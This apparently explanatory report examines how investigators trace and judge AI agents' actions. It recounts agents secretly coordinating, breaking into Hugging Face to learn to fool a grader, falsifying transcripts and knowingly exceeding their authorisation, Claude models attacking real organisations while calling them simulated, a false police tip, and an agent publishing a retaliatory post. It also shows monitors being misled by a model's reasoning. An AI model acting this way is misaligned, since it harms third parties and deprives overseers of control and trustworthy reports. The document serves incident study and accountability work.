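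A missing rule doesn't prove why an agent misbehaved. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, the cheating began before the first compaction, when the agents still had all three rules. Chu tested whether a summary made a difference by restoring the simulated environment to the moment of compaction and rerunning the agent with the suspect sentences replaced by neutral text. Removing false approvals reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. A company that had saved the state of its workflow could test the effect of a lost approval rule the same way.

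## What have investigators been able to establish after real incidents?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. The agents left long transcripts of their actions and reasoning, a far richer record than most audits will have. Yet OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in, and investigators still disagree about what the agents were trying to achieve.

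### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of these tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

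The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but they found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

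### Who noticed, and when?

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, two days after they got in, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. By then it had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking about its own data.

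On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and an OpenAI server name. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

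OpenAI had received earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it should not have had.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and its message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. They rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

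OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warning signs. The July response looks more like debugging than auditing, since staff repaired the service but do not seem to have established what the agents had been using it for.

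OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning with a system that it says would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. It is harder to show that the system will catch future incidents.

### Six days with the records

Two staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

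On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and later received about 200 more. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. The investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material.

On the second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

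OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. When they repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six only to an agent. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

Investigators cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete, and this test is a practical way to check. Because the board and the transcripts were separate records, any message on the board could reveal a missing transcript. The test would miss agents that communicated only elsewhere, though the investigators' other searches suggested that only a small minority of communication happened there.

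Reading the transcripts was harder than collecting them, because many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model.

The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

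### What did the agents want?

An auditor who saw only the agents' tool calls, and not their reasoning, would struggle to guess why they broke into Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags without completing the tasks, and could have passed by submitting them. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each flag. They broke in partly to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running.

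METR's analysis agents labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have several:

| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
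| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also assigned each agent one main motive. About 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' attempts. METR therefore concludes that the attack was mainly about the scoring, whereas OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

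METR's account seems better supported, because it gives counts and many of the agents were already confident their task had no solution. But the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The disagreement matters because an agent looking for its own answer is cheating on one task, while many of these agents were trying to find a method that hundreds of others could use.

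There is better evidence that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators often found such statements and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

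Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

### What METR could not determine

The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification, or that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

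The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. In its own report, OpenAI says that agents sometimes earned rewards in training for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. METR had not seen that report before publication and did not check its claims.

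### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July and had found three by the next day. Across 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

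The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic had reached two organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and it took about a day to find once someone looked.

The search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

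It is reassuring that the search found all four known cases again, but four are too few to estimate how many it might miss. Claude could also be misled by what it reads. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning, the monitors missed one of the three original incidents because the model's reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake.

### Two readings of the same transcripts

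In that incident, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was simulated.

In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value. It said that Claude had believed the systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. By then it had run experiments on the transcript:

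- **Showing the evidence separately.** Other instances of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident without the rest of the transcript. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions.
- **Strengthening the evidence.** Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.
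- **Removing the doubt.** When a line of output stated outright that the server was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

If the model had attacked mainly because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, but it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The experiments are limited because another model simulated the tool results in longer reruns and language models graded many of the answers.

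Reruns also cast doubt on an apparent success. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism, but in most reruns the same model continued the attack. An auditor with only the original log could have wrongly concluded that the model would reliably stop.

### A false tip to the police

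On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website, writing that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description. It was working on an automated assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

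According to reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, and told them it had discovered the tip on 28 September. On 9 October it disclosed the case in a report on unintended actions on real websites. The police had a copy of the tip in their records all along but had no reason to connect it with an AI company.

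The instructions are the best available clue to why it happened. They told Claude not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not expressly forbid submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). A checker limited to those explicit rules might have passed the run, depending on what it counted as destructive, even though anyone who had considered the possibility of Claude submitting a murder tip would have forbidden it.

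Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. This fits some of the other cases, such as two in which models got data for free that normally costs money. It fits the tip less well, because Claude had not been explicitly banned from submitting forms. Claude may have been completing an example task it had set itself. The statement was false either way, but the form does not show whether Claude was trying to mislead the police.

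Geo News also reports that OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal, the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. The Geo News report does not give the date of the intrusion or the agent's purpose.

### The cases compared

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's hacking tests | Philadelphia tip | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
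| From action to detection | Two days at most for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | About three months for the earliest of the first three, seven for the fourth | 72 days | No dates given |
| From action to attribution | Nine days | Same as detection | Same as detection | No dates given |
| Evidence of purpose | Agents' reasoning and messages | Reasoning, follow-up questions, reruns | Instructions and text of the form | None given |
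| Who investigated | Hugging Face, OpenAI and its advisers, METR with Redwood Research | Anthropic, with a METR investigation agreed | Anthropic; police checked their own records | Not stated |
| What stayed unknown | Whether subtler falsification escaped notice | The root cause of the biased reasoning | Why Claude submitted the form | Agent's purpose |

Anthropic needed no extra time to identify the agents in its cases because it started with its own models' transcripts. Hugging Face had to work back from the damage and needed OpenAI's help to identify the agents involved.

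### How much access should investigators have?

The findings changed a great deal as investigators gained access, which is the best argument for wide access. METR's first set of transcripts omitted most of the relevant activity, and the investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified records. Anthropic discovered an incident that its own search had missed just by preparing files for outsiders. Outside investigators can also disagree with a company in public, as METR did about the agents' motives.

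Companies have given reasons for limiting what they disclose. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it let METR publish only 30 of the more than 100 verbatim reasoning excerpts in the private report and removed some figures. It also said that collecting all the data METR first asked for would take substantial extra time. Anthropic initially withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

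These are better reasons for keeping material from the public than from investigators. METR read unredacted transcripts and says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The restrictions on dates and questions probably limited the investigation more than the redactions did, because they left OpenAI as the only source on how the behaviour had developed and why earlier warnings had not stopped it.

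METR's access also depended on OpenAI's invitation. The investigators took no payment beyond the free credits, but they acknowledge that they need good relations with companies. They knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they say this influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permits employees to share confidential information. In July, Anthropic said the two were also discussing access to the models themselves. Such access could matter a great deal for questions of purpose, because the reruns overturned Anthropic's first reading of Mythos 5. OpenAI had good reason to cut off access to a model that had just helped attack another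 company, but METR then could not test whether that model's stated reasons explained its actions. A company could keep such a model contained and still allow these tests by letting investigators run it in a sealed environment with simulated tools.

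## How is an action traced to an agent, a component and a person?

Hugging Face could reconstruct what its intruders had done, but it needed OpenAI's help to find out whose agents they were. A company can have the same problem with its own agents, because many logs record which account took an action but not who or what was using the account.

Suppose the accounts agent is really two agents. A clerk tells a planning agent to clear today's invoices. The planning agent reads the invoice, matches it to the order and tells a payment agent to pay it in two parts. The payment agent calls the bank connection, a piece of software that logs in to the bank and makes the transfers. What the bank's log shows depends on the credential that this software uses:

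| Credential | Entry in the bank's log | Who could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service account | "accounts-payable paid 9,800" | Any employee, script or agent that can use the account |
| The clerk's own access token | "The clerk paid 9,800" | The clerk, or any agent that holds the token |
| A delegation record | "The payment agent paid 9,800 for the clerk" | The named agent, unless someone misused its credentials |

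An access token is data that a service accepts as proof of permission. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, an article by the login software company Auth0, warns that when an agent uses a user's token, the log can make it appear that "user X did Y". The user may have approved the access once, long before the agent used it in a background job. A shared service account is worse for an auditor because the log doesn't even contain the user's name.

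Auth0 recommends giving every agent run an identifier and copying it into each system's log. For sensitive actions, it also suggests asking the user for separate approval through a phone notification and giving the agent a token only if the user agrees. The log then contains the request and the user's answer. In the invoice case, a run identifier would link the clerk's instruction to both transfers, but only in systems that record the identifier, and the bank's system may not.

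### Delegation records

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to put both the person and the agent on record. Their design extends OpenID Connect, an established login standard. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The clerk logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed ID token that identifies the clerk.
2. The clerk registers the payment agent with the provider. An agent-ID token contains the agent's unique identifier and may also describe its abilities and limitations.
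3. The clerk signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and can set limits, an expiry time and a way to revoke the permission.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the bank. The bank checks the signatures, the expiry time and the limits before it accepts a payment, and can then log the clerk and the agent together.

Agents may also pass work to each other. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate its permission in a structured form. The user or the first agent then approves the restatement, and the system logs it. The payment agent might restate "pay this invoice within policy" as "up to 10,000 euros per payment". A clerk who saw that wording might notice that it lets the agent split a larger invoice into several payments. But if the planning agent gives the approval, a person might never see the wording.

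South and colleagues consider limits written in ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They propose having a language model translate these limits into fixed rules, which the user would be asked to check. They acknowledge that users may miss translation mistakes, and that people who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without reading them.

Records are harder to connect when several companies are involved. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, Fortune, August 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The retailer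 accepted a valid token, and the instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems.

Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference that is sent with every request and recorded in every company's log. The agent's provider would bind this reference to a signed record of the limits the user approved, and the retailer would check the purchase against that record before accepting it.

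Some payment systems already do part of this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, expresses a user's permission as a signed "mandate". According to *Provable Authority* (2026), a hash ties the mandate to the contents of the transaction, and the protocol returns a receipt. Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't decide who bears a loss, how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. The US standards institute NIST is also working on agent identity, but its draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents that operate inside one organisation and leaves those that work across organisations for later.

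Companies may also have little reason to fill the gap. An opinion article in Observer argues that each company can use its own log to defend itself, while a record of what passed between companies would help to assign blame. This seems a serious obstacle to tracing consumer purchases, but it is less of one for the accounts agent, because a single company controls everything up to the bank and can require its agents to carry a run identifier.

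### What does a valid signature prove?

A valid signature on a delegation token is good evidence that someone with the clerk's private key signed exactly that text. If the bank also checked the limits and the expiry time, an auditor can conclude that the payment was within the permission the clerk signed.

The signature doesn't show that the clerk read the text or had the right to grant the permission. A clerk could sign a token for payments of 50,000 euros without having the authority to permit them. *Provable Authority* proposes checking an agent's permission against the company's record of who may authorise what, the same record it uses for its employees.

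Someone could also use a valid mandate twice, so the second of two identical payments of 9,800 euros could be an authorised instalment or a repeat of the first. *Provable Authority* cites an extension to AP2 that makes each mandate work only once. The paper's own protocol also counts each payment against a total. If the company had set that total at 10,000 euros per invoice, the system would have refused the second transfer.

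None of this shows the agent's purpose. South and colleagues let the delegation token include a summary of the agent's goal, such as "clear today's invoices". Both transfers fit that goal and a limit of 10,000 euros per payment. The signatures would be valid whether the agent was trying to meet the due date or to avoid a review.

### Finding the component that made the difference

Identity records can show that the payment agent made the transfers, but not which part of the system led to the split. The payment agent may have been following the planning agent's message, and the planning agent may have been following a badly worded limit.

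One way to find out is the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened but for a particular action. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it for systems in which agents take turns. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run and replace agent *i*'s mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps unchanged. The mistake is a "decisive error" if the failure becomes a success:

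Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with a correct action at step t) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. The definition assumes that the agents then carry out the later steps correctly, which real agents may not do.

To apply the test to the invoice, the company would restore a test copy of the workflow to the moment before the planning agent sent its message. It would replace "pay in two parts" with an instruction such as "pay in line with policy" and let the payment agent continue. A single rerun would prove little, because a language model's output is partly random. The payment agent might still split the bill, or might ask for approval only by chance.

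The company therefore needs many reruns with each message. Suppose the payment agent splits the bill in 60 of 100 reruns with the original message and in 10 of 100 with the replacement. If those rates are accurate, at most 10 of the 60 splits would have happened anyway, so the original message made the difference in at least 50 of them, or 83%. An auditor could say the original message probably caused the split in the disputed run. The 83% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 reruns with each message.

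The test can also miss a component that contributed to the action. If the payment agent splits every bill above the limit regardless of its instructions, replacing the planning agent's message doesn't change the outcome, even though the planning agent recommended a split.

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to decide what the "correct" action would have been. The planning agent's message was an error only if the limit applied to the whole invoice, and rerunning the agents can't show whether it did.

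### Can a model find the cause by reading the log?

Reruns cost money and require a saved copy of the workflow, so researchers have also tried using a language model to find the decisive error from the log. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents that had to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web.

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total studying the logs to label the responsible agent and step. Before discussing their labels, each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own. Three methods were then tested using GPT-4o. The figures below average the results for automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the question.

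| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read step by step and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best accuracies, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods, and the second is barely better than guessing. For the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero. The methods were more useful across many runs. In the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures. That could help a company decide what to repair, but it is a poor basis for blaming an agent for a particular payment.

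Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) point out in *CoLFA* that the step where a wrong statement appears may not be the one that caused the failure, because an error may become visible only after other agents have used it, and agents sometimes correct earlier errors. Their method starts from the final result and works backwards through the handoffs between agents. In four tests, it was about 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method at finding the step that caused the failure, and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

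*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces how information moves between steps. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent uses it to compare two rankings and overlooks *Demon Slayer*, so at step 19 the system answers that the rankings share five films, when they actually share six. The method correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error.

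On Who&When, this method identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in just over half (52.7%), using GLM-5.2. With the same model, the best of the three original methods found the right step in 31.5% of cases. Newer models therefore probably account for some of the progress since 2025, and tracing dependencies for much of the rest.

### Easier tests with planted errors

Scores are higher on a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's creators produced 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. The labels therefore meet the but-for test (without the error, the run succeeded) and no longer depend on experts' opinions. Deng and colleagues' method identified the faulty step in 80.3% of 300 such runs.

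Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) did better still in *RecordRoute* with a much simpler program. It uses the words and word fragments in each log entry to rank the entries by how likely they are to contain the error. After training on labelled failures, it found the exact step in 90.9% of the runs with planted errors. On TraceElephant, a set of 218 agent failures with no planted errors, it found the exact step in only 27.1%, though this was still better than the other methods compared.

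Some of that gap arises because the program had to choose from an average of 27 steps in the natural failures, compared with six in the planted ones, and had far fewer natural failures to learn from. Planted errors can also leave marks that have little to do with what caused the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on Who&When Pro had learned to look for the point where one agent's reasoning text stopped. They beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but lost up to 99 points when the researchers added more task-related reasoning after that point.

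An auditor should therefore give more weight to the results on natural failures and use them to choose which steps to examine or rerun first. But those results cover only runs already known to have failed. In the invoice run, the supplier received payment on time, so a model asked to find the "decisive error" would first have to determine whether there was one.

### When only the text is left

Sometimes the log is missing altogether. An employee may paste an agent's text into a report or an email, where nothing shows which agent wrote it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose building the evidence into the text itself:

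1. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly changes the probabilities of the words it chooses.
2. An auditor with a registry of the keys moves through the text in short stretches and scores how well each one fits each agent's key.
3. Where the best-fitting agent changes, the auditor marks a boundary between authors.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two ordinary language models given only the text got less than a third right. The signals had no clear effect on how well the agents solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

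Knowing who wrote a passage is only a first step towards finding out who caused a failure. Nian and colleagues removed all agent names from Who&When logs and applied the three methods described earlier. These identified the responsible agent in 0% to 4.2% of cases without the signals and in 21.5% to 24.5% with them. However, their baseline figures match those for the benchmark's automatically generated systems, where Zhang and colleagues put random guessing at 29.1%, so an auditor with a list of the agents could apparently have done better by picking one at random.

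The method also requires every agent to cooperate before a dispute arises. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. The method doesn't reveal which agents communicated with each other. It might identify the author of a misleading email to a supplier, but a bank transfer of 9,800 euros contains too little text to carry the signal.

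### An attack with no known operator

In February 2026, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). The agent's name and account were public, but nobody knew who was running it.

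Shambaugh examined the public record of the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the library's code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, describes 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether a person had told the software to retaliate.

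The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to a later post by Shambaugh on The Shamblog, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" and said it had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

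Shambaugh couldn't check this because there were no activity logs beyond GitHub. Based on details such as the speed of the writing and the style of the apostrophes, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. These figures come from one well-informed victim, and better records could change them a great deal.

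It is also unclear who wrote one line of the agent's instructions, "Don't stand down." The file containing the instructions included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator said they didn't know when the line had appeared. A dated history of the file could show whether the operator or the agent added the line, and the operator's messages could show whether anyone ordered the attack. A delegation record would have identified the operator at once, but it would not have answered either question.

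### Causing an action and answering for it

The AI Incident Database lists the deployer of MJ Rathbun as unknown. The cause of the attack is uncertain, but if someone identified the operator, there would be a strong case for holding that person answerable whether or not they ordered the post. Whoever set up the agent gave it a blog, told it to respond without asking, and left it running for six days after the attack.

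The cause of the invoice split could be much clearer than who is responsible for it. Reruns might show that the planning agent's message almost certainly led to the split. The company would still have to decide whether the clerk, the author of the limit or the agent's supplier should answer for it, and it couldn't use the but-for test to choose between them. The split might also never have happened if the approver had been at work that afternoon, but nobody would blame the approver for taking a day off.

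## Who has to answer for what an agent did?

Suppose the supplier's invoice for 19,600 euros was 3,000 euros too high, and that anyone reviewing it would have noticed. The accounts agent's split payment then cost the company money, at least until the supplier repays it. Asking who is "responsible" for the loss could mean any of four things:

- who caused it, in the sense that it would not have happened without them
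- who is to blame, because they acted badly and could have acted otherwise
- who owes compensation
- who has to explain what happened

Different parties may be responsible in different ways. The planning agent's message may have caused the split, while the clerk is to blame for ignoring a warning. The agent's supplier may owe compensation under its contract, and the finance director may have to explain the loss to the board. People can owe compensation without being to blame, as employers often do when an employee makes a mistake at work. The agent can cause a loss and produce an explanation, but it has no money to pay compensation and bears no consequences if the explanation is false.

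### What did anyone ask for?

The answers also depend on how close the action was to what people wanted. Three cases cover most of the range:

1. **An instructed action.** The clerk tells the agent to pay the invoice in two halves so that nobody has to approve it.
2. **A foreseeable by-product.** The clerk tells the agent to get the invoice paid today. Nobody mentions splitting it, but anyone who thought about the deadline and the limit on single payments could have predicted a split.
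3. **An action nobody asked for.** In May 2026, a working group convened by IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a discussion paper on liability for agents. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* retells an example from it. A user tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning shows that it knew this was serious and would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

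An auditor needs the clerk's message to tell the first two cases apart, because without it both would appear as "read, match, pay, pay". The clerk is clearly to blame in one and may have done nothing wrong in the other.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004, Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can justly answer for some of the things that learning machines do. The argument has four steps:

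1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and the operating manual passes control to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
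3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, in surroundings its maker may never have seen. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything it will do, and supervising it may be impossible or too expensive.
4. So for some of its actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias thinks people will not give up such machines, so society has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

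AI agents fit the third step imperfectly. The language model inside an agent usually stays the same while the agent works, and only its input text changes. But the problem of prediction remains, because nobody can tell from inspecting the model what it will do with every invoice.

The argument does not apply to the instructed split, because the clerk knew what the agent would do and chose it. There are two main replies to the argument in the other two cases.

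### Deciding to delegate

The first reply is that people control the decision to use the agent, even if they can't predict each of its actions. Matthias partly accepts this. He says in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point.

Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will work. That is true, but someone deciding whether to install a lift needs this kind of information. Similarly, if tests show that an agent splits one in 50 large invoices, the company can't tell which one it will split next, but it can still decide whether that rate is acceptable, change the limit, or keep large invoices away from the agent.

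Negligence law is closer to this reply than to Matthias's first step. As The Business Times explains, the defendant only needs to have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A finance director who set a limit on single payments could have foreseen that a person or an agent would split a bill to stay under it.

The reply is weaker for the hacked server. A user who wants a place in a class has little reason to expect the agent to break into a server. The agent's developer has more reason, particularly since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that such breaches become easier to call foreseeable as they become more common. An action that nobody could have predicted in 2024 may therefore count as a foreseeable by-product by 2027, at least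 for a company that builds agents.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

The second reply is that the law can decide beforehand who answers for an agent, whether or not they could have predicted its actions. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay that takes this approach. Gervais and Nay point out that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and make employers answer for employees. Courts could similarly attribute an agent's conduct to its developer, deployer or user without treating the agent as a legal person.

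Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional:

- how far it went beyond what a person had directed
- how persistently it pursued its goal around obstacles
- whether its designers meant people to trust or depend on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- how risky the setting was

No court has adopted these as a test. The class-booking agent would score highly on the first two, and the fourth depends partly on the log.

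Assigning responsibility in advance works well for compensation and explanation. A law could make the developer pay for the hacked server and explain what went wrong, even if everyone who worked there had been careful. Such a law can't make a careful person blameworthy, so Matthias may be right that some harms leave nobody to blame. This seems tolerable if the victims are compensated and someone has to find out what happened. As Matthias notes, society already shares the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance.

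### Many hands, and the nearest pair

Often, so many parties contribute to an agent's action that it is hard to assign responsibility, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Business Times lists the developers of the model and its tools, the providers of the platform and cloud servers, the deployer, and the user. Each has only partial control over what the agent does.

The invoice split could have such a history. Perhaps one person wrote the limit without mentioning invoice totals, another copied it into the agent's instructions, a third gave the agent access to the bank, and nobody appointed a deputy for the approver. Each decision would be defensible, and it may be hard to call any one the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex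 systems make one harder to give.

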